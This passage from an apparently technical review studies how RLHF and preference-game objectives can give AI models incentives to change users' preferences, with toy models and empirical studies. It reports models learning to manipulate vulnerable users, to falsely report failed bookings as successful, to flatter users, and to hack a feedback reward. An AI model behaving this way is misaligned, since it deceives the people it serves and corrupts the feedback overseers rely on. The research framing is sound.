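U_final = Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Now the original Bob's objection disappears from the total, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion in retrospect.

| Steps | Do nothing, under either objective | Always show, real-time | Always show, final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
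| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob is optimal only if the reward gained afterward makes up for the reward lost in converting him. Under the final-self objective, converting him is optimal even if there is only one step. The original Bob would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues object that the real-time objective adds up scores from different selves as if they shared a common scale. This is their answer to the possible defence that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he spends nine steps out of ten delighted. The original Bob can't fix the problem by making his −100 score more negative for longer horizons. If he may adjust his scores to get his way, the converted Bob may too, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

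Another of their examples makes the defence harder to maintain. A person in the original state gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. Whenever the system influences them, they move to a changed state, in which they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. Yet over ten steps, inaction earns a real-time total of 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185. The original self would score the influencing policy at 5 and inaction at 50, and the changed self would score them at 205 and 250. Maximising the real-time total therefore leads to a policy that both selves rank below inaction, because the changed self gives higher scores to both actions.

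Scoring every step by a person's initial preferences avoids this problem, but it can keep those preferences from changing after the developer measures them.

### When long horizons guarantee an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about the real-time objective for a simple class of deterministic DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, and starts in θ_old. Only a particular action in some reachable state moves them to θ_new, and they can't go back.

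Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step, as felt at the time, when the system follows π from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s_new be the state of the world just after the change, and Π_old the set of policies that never cause it. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_new, θ_new) − max over π' in Π_old of r̄(π', s₀, θ_old) > ε

for a positive ε, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can please the changed person more, on average, than it could ever please the unchanged person, then with enough time it is optimal to change them.

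The proof constructs a policy that goes straight to the state where the change is possible, makes the change, and then does at least as well as π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps. However bad they are, their effect on the average vanishes as the horizon grows, so the constructed policy's average ends up more than ε above that of any policy in Π_old. Carroll and colleagues then choose a horizon long enough for it to beat every policy in Π_old, treating this set as finite. That leaves out policies whose behaviour depends on the time, but in a finite process without chance, such policies can gain only a bounded amount over the best repeating one, so the conclusion still holds.

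The theorem does not quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. But the same arithmetic applies. The long-run averages are 100 and 10, and the initial loss is soon made up. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a short horizon does not guarantee safety, since clickbait can be optimal even for a recommender that looks only one step ahead.

### How closely RLHF fits

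Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are the clearest example of the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. For language models the match depends on what counts as a step and on when people give their feedback. Carroll and colleagues suggest these correspondences:

| Training set-up | One step | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
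| Standard RLHF on single responses | A token | Final self |
| Standard RLHF on single responses | A conversation turn | Next step only |
| Users rate every reply, and training maximises the total | A conversation turn | Real-time |
| Users rate the whole conversation at the end | A conversation turn | Final self |
| Developer learns the reward first, then trains on long simulated conversations | A conversation turn | Initial self |

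The first row depends on raters judging a response after reading it. By then, the response may have influenced how they judge it by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. Carroll and colleagues argue that without special measures, RLHF may train a model to win raters over by any such means.

The comparison requires a rater to begin each response in the same fresh state and then score it by the preferences they have after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues concede is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes". The correspondences in general also assume that the recorded state reveals the person's cognitive state, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the people and situations the model will encounter. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward blends the preferences of many people in many states.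 Carroll and colleagues expect incentives for influence to remain in that case, but they argue for this only informally.

Even so, the first row describes persuasion within a single comparison, which can leave the comparison function unchanged. It doesn't by itself give a model a reason to change what users prefer over months. The case for such a reason is much stronger in the third and fourth rows, where users rate a model that has already been working on them. (Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive to influence raters could also turn into one to influence the people in the conversations they rate, but they leave the details to future work.)

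### From rewards to comparisons

A preference game has no reward function, so the definition needs restating. Carroll and colleagues don't do this, but only a small change is necessary. Write P_θ(y ≻ y' | x) for the comparison function of a person, or a population, in cognitive state θ, and let Pₜ be the comparison function that holds at time t. A policy π influences comparisons if

Pr(P₀, P₁, P₂, … | π) ≠ Pr(P₀, P₁, P₂, … | π₀)

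An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences comparisons. The definition allows the comparison functions to contain cycles and does not require scores for individual responses.

In a game, how well a policy does depends on its opponent, so the "best" policy has to mean an equilibrium policy. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) similarly defines influence incentives at a Nash equilibrium. An agent has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent played a non-optimal policy, however the other players best responded. This includes changes that are only side effects. In one of the paper's examples, two people each have an AI assistant that learns its goals by watching its owner, and one assistant can poison the other person to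 stop them from giving feedback. Ward compares the equilibrium with what would happen if the agent played differently, but for preference games it is more useful to compare it with what people would have preferred without the model. A preference game then creates an influence incentive if every equilibrium policy, once deployed, changes the comparison function relative to its natural evolution.

Using only win rates as the objective removes the incentive to make someone easier to please across the board. The person whose changed self scores everything 20 points higher still scores inaction 5 points above influence. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the person prefers inaction about 99.3% of the time both before and after the change, so the comparison function is the same.

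A policy can gain by reversing someone's preferences. Suppose Bob prefers conspiracy theories to ordinary news 10% of the time, but 90% of the time once the policy has shown him a conspiracy theory. The policy competes for his approval against a fixed rival that always offers ordinary news and doesn't affect his preferences. Bob judges each step by his preferences at that time. If the policy also offers ordinary news, it ties and earns 0.5 per step. If it always offers conspiracy theories, it earns 0.1 at the first step and 0.9 at each later step. Over two steps, both policies total 1, so there is no influence incentive, because one of the optimal policies leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, the totals are 1.5 and 1.9, and converting Bob is the only optimal choice. If Bob's final preferences are used to judge every step instead, conversion is ahead from the first step, by 0.9 to 0.5.

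More generally, a win rate against a fixed rival is just a reward between 0 and 1. If the rival is the reference policy μ, we can set

R_θ(x, y) = P_θ(y ≻ μ | x)

Theorem 1 then applies directly, given the same assumptions about how people change. If changed people would prefer the policy's answers to the rival's more often than unchanged people ever would, influencing people is optimal over a long enough horizon. This argument requires a fixed rival, but in a preference game the rival is also a trained policy and can exploit the change too.

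### Whether the change is a means or a side effect

An older line of work defines incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for the agent's decision D, a node for its utility U, and arrows that show what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses them to study instrumental control incentives. An agent making an optimal decision has such an incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change if X alone behaved as though the agent had made some other decision d. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes this, to a first approximation, as the agent benefiting from control over X or losing utility without it.

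Such an incentive is possible only if the graph has a directed path from D through X to U. For any single-decision diagram with such a path, *Agent Incentives* constructs an example in which the incentive exists. Every variable on the path in the example copies the one before it, so a decision of 1 produces a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility falls to 0.

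What the system shows Bob affects his outlook, and his outlook affects his later ratings, so the real-time objective has a path from the system's choices through Bob's outlook to its reward. The policy succeeds by changing Bob. If the system kept showing him conspiracy theories without converting him, it would earn −100 at every step.

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive more broadly. They imagine an objective that rewards only randomness in the system's behaviour. The optimal policy acts at random, and in some settings random behaviour would change people. Their definition counts this as an influence incentive because succeeding at the objective also changes people. A causal diagram shows no such incentive, because people's preferences don't affect the score.

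When users' opinions stay out of the training data, no path runs from their preferences to the payoff, so there is no instrumental control incentive, though the broader kind may remain. The causal definition is the better guide to what training actively selects for, and the broader one to what will happen to people. (The original causal definition covers only a single decision, so conversations over many turns require an extension of it.)

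### Systems that steer what they learn

A system can also gain by changing the feedback it learns from, whether or not the person's preferences change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies this problem in systems that learn a reward function while maximising it. If Bob's answers determine which goal the system will have, the system may get more reward by asking him a leading question whose answer gives it an easier goal.

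*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* distinguishes two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the system can't push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the system discovers but doesn't control. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. For example, a system might assign equal probability to its user wanting tea or coffee, then toss a coin instead of asking. The odds stay even, so the system hasn't pushed the result either way, but the learned reward now depends on the coin rather than on what the user wants.

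When a process is riggable, the system may follow a policy that is certain to lose reward under every reward function it is considering. Similarly, in the earlier case, the real-time objective led to a policy that both selves rejected. In both cases the system gives up reward by every standard in order to move to one that gives higher scores.

In a preference game, the policy can influence the preference model only if the developer keeps updating that model on judgements the policy can affect.

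An uninfluenceable learning process needs the system to discover some fact that doesn't depend on its own actions. A DR-MDP may have no such fact, because Bob's preferences after a year with the system depend on what the system does during that year. Careful learning can prevent the system from distorting its evidence about Bob, but it can't determine which of his possible preferences should count.

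### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

All these definitions describe optimal policies, but trained models aren't optimal. A critic can fairly say that an influence incentive shows what a perfect optimiser would do on a toy problem, and that real training may never find the policy that influences preferences.

Bob's example supports the critic up to a point. Suppose a policy shows conspiracy theories with the same probability p at each of three steps, whatever Bob's state. Its expected real-time total is

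30 − 550p + 620p²

At p = 1 this is 100, and at p = 0 it is 30, so there is an incentive to convert people. But the curve falls until p reaches about 0.44, so a training method that makes small improvements will move towards p = 0 and stay there if it starts below that point. The first conversions lower the objective because a policy that rarely shows conspiracy theories also doesn't satisfy the people it converts.

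The obstacle may not hold if the policy can recognise converted users. Suppose it has already learned always to show those users what they like, perhaps from people who arrived as believers. In three-step episodes, a small chance of converting other users still lowers the total reward. In episodes of four or more steps, it raises the total, and gradual training leads to conversion. So whether the incentive leads the policy to convert users depends on where training starts, how long the episodes are, and what the policy can tell about its users.

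Whether a model intends to change people's preferences is a separate question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's reasons for choosing its policy from whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. A model might change people's preferences because training happened to reward sentences that have this effect, even if nothing in the model amounts to a plan to change them.

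Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are simple, and present them as proof that each objective can fail. They also write that whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term influence remains an open empirical question. The incentive still matters to a developer who expects training to improve, because when every optimal policy changes what people prefer, better training could replace a policy that leaves them alone. The absence of an incentive is only partly reassuring, since a badly trained model can change people's preferences even when its objective doesn't reward doing so.

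## Evidence that models shift users' judgements and that training exploits it

Carroll and colleagues left open whether real systems learn to exert the influence that their definitions describe. For preference games, the question is whether using a model changes which answers people prefer, and whether training on people's feedback teaches the model to make the changes that raise its score. Researchers have good evidence that models change people's opinions, but much less evidence on preferences between responses, which the comparison function records.

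### Changes of opinion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, opinions moved towards the persuader's side by these amounts:

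| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI systems were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure what models can do, and an ordinary assistant may persuade less. The experiments also suggest that the AI's advantage came from writing quickly and at length. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower version's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt that they had learned about 12 points less from it. Because the more persuasive version got better ratings, a developer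 who trained on such ratings could make a model more persuasive without intending to. Participants' judgements of honesty did little to restrain this, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Most of the change had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and 2,782 of them rated the proposals once more. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but about four and a half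 months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody has shown whether the small effects that remain after one conversation add up when someone talks to the same assistant every day.

A model can also change opinions without arguing. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. In a survey afterwards, this group's own views leaned towards that answer.

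In the terms of the Dynamic Reward MDP, all these experiments measured a change in the person's cognitive state θ, but none measured the comparison function P_θ. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a policy, they might start to prefer essays that argue for it, or they might still prefer a balanced summary. In the second case, the change of opinion would not affect a preference game.

### Approval of flattering advice

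Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users, produce data more like the data that developers train on, because participants rate the responses as well as their own views. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

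In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, some participants believed the advice came from a human and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI rated it lower, but it shifted their judgement just as much.

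The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point difference is therefore between an approving chatbot and a critical one, and part of it may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

People may have rated the flattering version higher because they have always liked agreement, in which case the comparison function is fixed and rewards flattery. Or the conversation may have convinced them that they were right, so that an adviser who agreed with them seemed competent. That would be influence within a single judgement, like the persuasion of raters that Carroll and colleagues describe in ordinary RLHF. The experiments can't separate these explanations because each person saw only one version and rated it afterwards. Training on the ratings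 would favour flattery under either explanation, but neither implies that flattery today changes which of two answers the same person would choose next week on a different topic.

The greater willingness to return could also shift the comparison function by changing who uses the model, if people who dislike flattery leave.

### Tastes that change with use

Only one large experiment has tracked how much people like a style of response over weeks of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adding different multiples of one fixed vector to its internal activations. The multiple controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship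 with the user, from cold and formal to warm and self-disclosing. Each participant talked to one version, chosen at random, and rated it after every conversation.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings didn't differ between warm and cold versions and stayed stable over the month. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, drift that affected everyone equally can't explain why the engagement gap narrowed.

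To see what this might mean for a comparison function, suppose individual ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points, a figure invented for illustration. A random rating of a warm version would then be higher than a random rating of a cold one about 62% of the time in the first session and 55% in the last. A shift of that size would matter to a preference game, although the warm style would still win.

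People who used the cold versions came to like them more, but people who used the warm versions tired of them. This fits poorly with Wei and colleagues' assumption that tastes move towards whatever a model produces. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. In this case, repeated use would make the policy that won the early comparisons less popular.

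Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew faster with them, even as people found those versions less engaging. Warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A developer who optimised for return visits could therefore reward a style that people enjoyed less and less.

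The experiment still didn't measure a comparison function, because nobody compared a warm response with a cold one. A person who had tired of the warm version might still have picked it over the cold one. Apart from this trial, the most direct evidence is the small browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues. Neither study asked people to choose between the same two responses before and after using a model.

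### Training on simulated users

Simulated users make it easier to study whether training exploits people's judgements, because a researcher can decide what pleases them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then updated it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a pair to compare.

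Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users' destructive plans. As a booking assistant, it learned to report success when the booking had failed. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. The simulated users rewarded these behaviours, and the model learned them even where they went against its safety training.

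In Williams and colleagues' first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. They then made only a minority of users in the therapy setting vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harm only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

So few users are enough partly because the objective averages reward over users, and the model can respond differently to each kind of user it recognises. The reply that gets the highest reward from a vulnerable user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or 50%. When they are rarer, the model only has fewer examples to learn from. The same is true of a preference game, because its payoff is an average over prompts and a prompt can contain the user's history.

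In most of these settings, the model didn't have to change anyone's preferences. The vulnerable users had a fixed rule for giving feedback, and the model learned to satisfy it. The setting closest to an influence incentive had users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. If the model talked them into it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings of later replies, so the reward depended on changing the user. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences and nudge users towards trying it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, however.

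They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, since influencing the user should in theory bring more reward over longer horizons. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond the level seen with one or two steps. The prediction is about optimal policies, so results from unstable training hardly test it.

The safeguards had mixed results. Safety examples made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, yet they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

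All the feedback came from models following the researchers' prompts, so the experiment can't show how common vulnerable users are or how real ones would react. It mainly shows that even a simple training method, which explores only by random sampling, can lead a model to learn manipulation that earns reward, without anyone asking for it.

### Competition for an audience

Like a preference game, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used choices between two messages. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people who read two messages, commented on them and picked one. In the "text feedback" version, each model learned to imitate the message that the majority chose and to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model then checked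 the messages for several kinds of harm.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm checked | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
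| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Training for approval usually increased deception, but Llama's social media posts won more contests after training and contained less disinformation. In the Qwen sales test, misrepresentation rose although the model won barely more often, so the audience can't have rewarded it much. Most messages were not flagged before or after training.

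El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who chose between product descriptions written by the trained and untrained Llama models. The participants picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is evidence that approval from simulated audiences can carry over to humans. Only a few of the trained model's descriptions were misleading, so the result doesn't show that people chose them for that reason. The simulated audience also kept the same personas throughout, so the models won by writing what the audience already liked.

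### Training on real users

Meta has published results from training on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week.

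They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. To test it, they scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimised for hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score for each version and the change in heart reactions in live tests. They then trained a larger model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was near the average of one in a thousand, the larger gain meant about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

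The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Under too much optimization pressure, it also began to hack the reward. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and the model learned to produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This shows that training can exploit quirks in how real people give feedback.

Han and colleagues didn't report whether users' tastes changed. The high correlation is weak evidence that those tastes hadn't changed much across the ten earlier versions, because a reward model trained on past reactions would predict badly if each new version had taught people to like different things. But a correlation can't show a change that raised or lowered every version's rate equally, and ten data points are too few to rule out smaller shifts.

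In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

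This is the best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation is a judgement rather than the result of an experiment that removed only the new reward. The episode also lasted only days, and users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain their good ratings of the update.

### Whether the loop feeds itself

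Long-term influence would need a longer loop, in which a model changes its users, their feedback changes the next model, and that model changes them further. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed such a loop for beliefs. According to Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Qiu and colleagues analysed the effects of past model updates and simulated the exchange of beliefs with language models that learned from text in their prompts. Such a simulation can show that beliefs may lock in if people and models keep adopting each other's views, but not how strongly real people adopt a model's views. Changes after a model update could also have other causes.

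Roe and colleagues tested only the model's half of the loop. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, blissful tone, and trained each generation on text from the one before. When each generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. In the version that used free-form documents, it grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. When the trait did strengthen, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case the model ended up writing little except emojis.

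Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), where they always labelled the latest model's responses as preferred to the original model's. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the optimistic and blissful traits grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the text stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

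The formula for the optimal RLHF policy helps explain the difference. Suppose that every cycle gives a response the same reward r, and that the penalty applies to moving away from the model that the cycle started with. One cycle multiplies the response's probability by exp(r/τ), up to normalisation. If the next cycle starts from the result, it applies the factor again, so that after k cycles

πₖ(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(k·r(y)/τ)

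Five cycles at τ = 0.1 thus have the same effect as one cycle at τ = 0.02. If each cycle instead restarts from μ, the factor applies only once. Real training won't follow this idealised formula exactly, but the formula shows how a penalty that looks strong in each cycle can allow a large change over many cycles.

These results count against the idea that any model trained on its own output will exaggerate its traits. They are weaker evidence about influence on users, because no users took part. Roe and colleagues assumed that people would always prefer the newest model, and suggest that the process Qiu and colleagues describe might produce this preference. If people tired of a trait, as they tired of the warm chatbots, the labels would eventually change and the trait might stop growing. The preference-optimisation tests also did not cover sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues name as a natural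 candidate for this kind of growth.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments trained a policy with a preference game. El and Zou came closest by using pairwise choices, but they trained models to imitate the winning messages and didn't look for an equilibrium. The training results are still relevant, because a preference game also rewards whatever wins approval. But these results can't show whether an equilibrium policy would change its users' comparisons or benefit from doing so.

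A direct test would randomly assign people to use one of two models, or neither, for several weeks. Before and after, everyone would choose between the same pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them. The group with no model would show how much preferences change without one. Some pairs would cover subjects that people had never discussed with the model, to see whether a change extends beyond a single topic. Others would come with the relevant facts, to help separate changed tastes from changed beliefs. Repeating the choices some weeks after people stopped using the models would show whether any change lasts.

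If each person judged one pair, such a test would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 per group. The test would need fewer people if each judged many pairs, but doubling the pairs per person would not halve the number of people, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

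Researchers would need to train two policies with the same preference-game method over several rounds to find out whether training exploits the change. One policy would learn from comparisons made by people who had been using it, and the other from comparisons made by people who had never used either policy. If the first policy changed its users' choices more than the second did, and won more comparisons among them because of that change, training would have exploited the policy's influence on its users. Williams and colleagues point out that repeated deployment to real users would be costly and, in settings like theirs, ethically difficult. Researchers could avoid much of the ethical problem by studying harmless tastes, such as a preference for short answers or a formal tone.

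## What happens to a preference game when the policy changes the comparisons

If such a test found that people's choices depend on the model they have been using, a preference game would need a separate comparison function for each policy a developer might deploy. For policy π, this function P_π(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a person who has been using π prefers response y to y' given prompt x. Ordinary preference games are the special case in which P_π is the same for every π.

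The equilibrium now depends on whose comparisons the developer collects. A natural requirement is that a policy should still be an equilibrium once people have got used to it. Call a policy π self-consistent if it is a Nash equilibrium of the preference game with comparison function P_π. No preference games of this kind appear to have been published, but researchers have studied closely related problems in which a prediction changes what it predicts.

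At least one self-consistent policy exists if there are finitely many responses and P_π changes continuously with π. For each π, the equilibria under P_π form a convex set, and as π approaches some policy, any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium under that policy's preferences. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some π is therefore an equilibrium under its own P_π. The theorem doesn't determine how many such policies there are or whether retraining would find one.

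### An example with two responses

The following example doesn't come from any paper and uses invented numbers. To some prompt, a model can give a plain response, a, or a persuasive one, b. People who have met only plain responses prefer b 30% of the time, but they come to like b the more they see of it. If a share q of the deployed model's responses is b, then

P_q(b ≻ a) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Assume also that people who never use the model choose as they would at q = 0.

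To retrain a model, a developer collects comparisons from current users, finds the equilibrium policy for those comparisons and deploys it. When there are only two possible responses, the equilibrium policy always gives the one the majority prefers. If people are evenly split, every policy is an equilibrium.

| Share of b deployed (q) | Users who prefer b | What retraining deploys next | Value of the game | Win rate against a, judged by the policy's own users |
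|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Always a | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1/6 | 40% | Always a | 1/2 | 48.3% |
| 1/3 | 50% | Anything | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 70% | Always b | 1/2 | 63.3% |
| 1 | 90% | Always b | 1/2 | 90% |

The self-consistent policies are q = 0, q = 1/3 and q = 1, but q = 1/3 is unstable. If the share of b is slightly above 1/3, most users prefer b and retraining moves the policy to q = 1. If it is slightly below, retraining moves the policy to q = 0. A method that takes small steps towards whichever option wins would also move away from 1/3, but more slowly.

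The value of the game can't help a developer choose between these policies, because it is 1/2 under any fixed table of comparisons. The usual guarantee doesn't help either, because each policy beats every rival among its own users. People who have used only a prefer it 70% of the time, and people who have used only b prefer it 90% of the time.

Requiring self-consistency doesn't create an influence incentive here, if that means every equilibrium policy changes people's comparisons, because the equilibrium at q = 0 leaves people as they were. But whether the process changes people depends on where it starts, and a developer who launches a model that is persuasive 40% of the time and then retrains still ends up at q = 1.

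### Selecting on the live win rate

A developer might instead give each candidate policy to a group of users for some weeks, then ask each group to compare its policy's responses with a fixed baseline that always answers a. The policy ties when it gives a and wins with probability P_q(b ≻ a) when it gives b, so its win rate is

q(0.3 + 0.6q) + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.2q + 0.6q²

The last column of the table shows this number, which is highest at q = 1, where it reaches 0.9. Selecting on it therefore creates an influence incentive. Each comparison is honest, and the developer may only be looking for the model that users like best, but 70% of people preferred the baseline before they encountered the winning policy.

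The curve is lowest at q = 1/6. As in Bob's case, a developer who started with a share of b below that and improved the policy in small steps would therefore go back to the plain response. Testing very different candidates against each other would reveal the persuasive policy immediately.

### When each policy has its own users

Now let two policies compete, each scored by its own users. Suppose the first gives b with probability p and the second with probability q. The first policy's payoff is

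0.5 + (p − q)(0.6p − 0.2)

and the second's is the same with p and q exchanged. For policies that always give the same response, the payoffs are as follows, with the first policy's listed first.

| | Second always gives a | Second always gives b |
|---|---|---|
| First always gives a | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| First always gives b | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When the policies differ, the payoffs add up to 1.6, so the game is no longer constant-sum. Both policies can have a large majority in their favor.

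The minimax argument also fails. If the first player has to commit to a policy, the second can always hold the first player's score to 0.5 or less by copying that policy. If the second player has to commit, the first can always get at least 0.63, even against the second player's best commitment, which is to give b two times in three. In a fixed preference game, the first player's best guaranteed score would be the same in both cases. Here no policy is a best reply to itself. Against a policy that always gives a, it is better to give b, and against a policy that sometimes gives b, always giving a earns more than a tie. The game has equilibria, but in them one policy always gives a and the other always gives b.

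Using the same judges for both policies makes the game constant-sum again, since every comparison that one policy wins the other loses. Suppose the judges have used each policy half the time, so that their tastes depend on the average of p and q. The first policy's payoff becomes

0.5 + (0.3p² − 0.2p) − (0.3q² − 0.2q)

The first bracket is largest at p = 1, whatever the rival does, so both players always give b. Shared judges thus restore the value of 1/2 but also create an incentive to influence people, because the only equilibrium policy is the one that changes people most.

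### Stable policies and optimal policies

The general theory of this kind of feedback comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. They distinguish two goals:

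- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data D(θ) that it has produced, if those data stay as they are while the alternatives are tested on them.

Retraining a stable model on fresh data produces the same model. In a preference game, a self-consistent policy corresponds to a stable model, and the policy with the highest live win rate corresponds to an optimal model.

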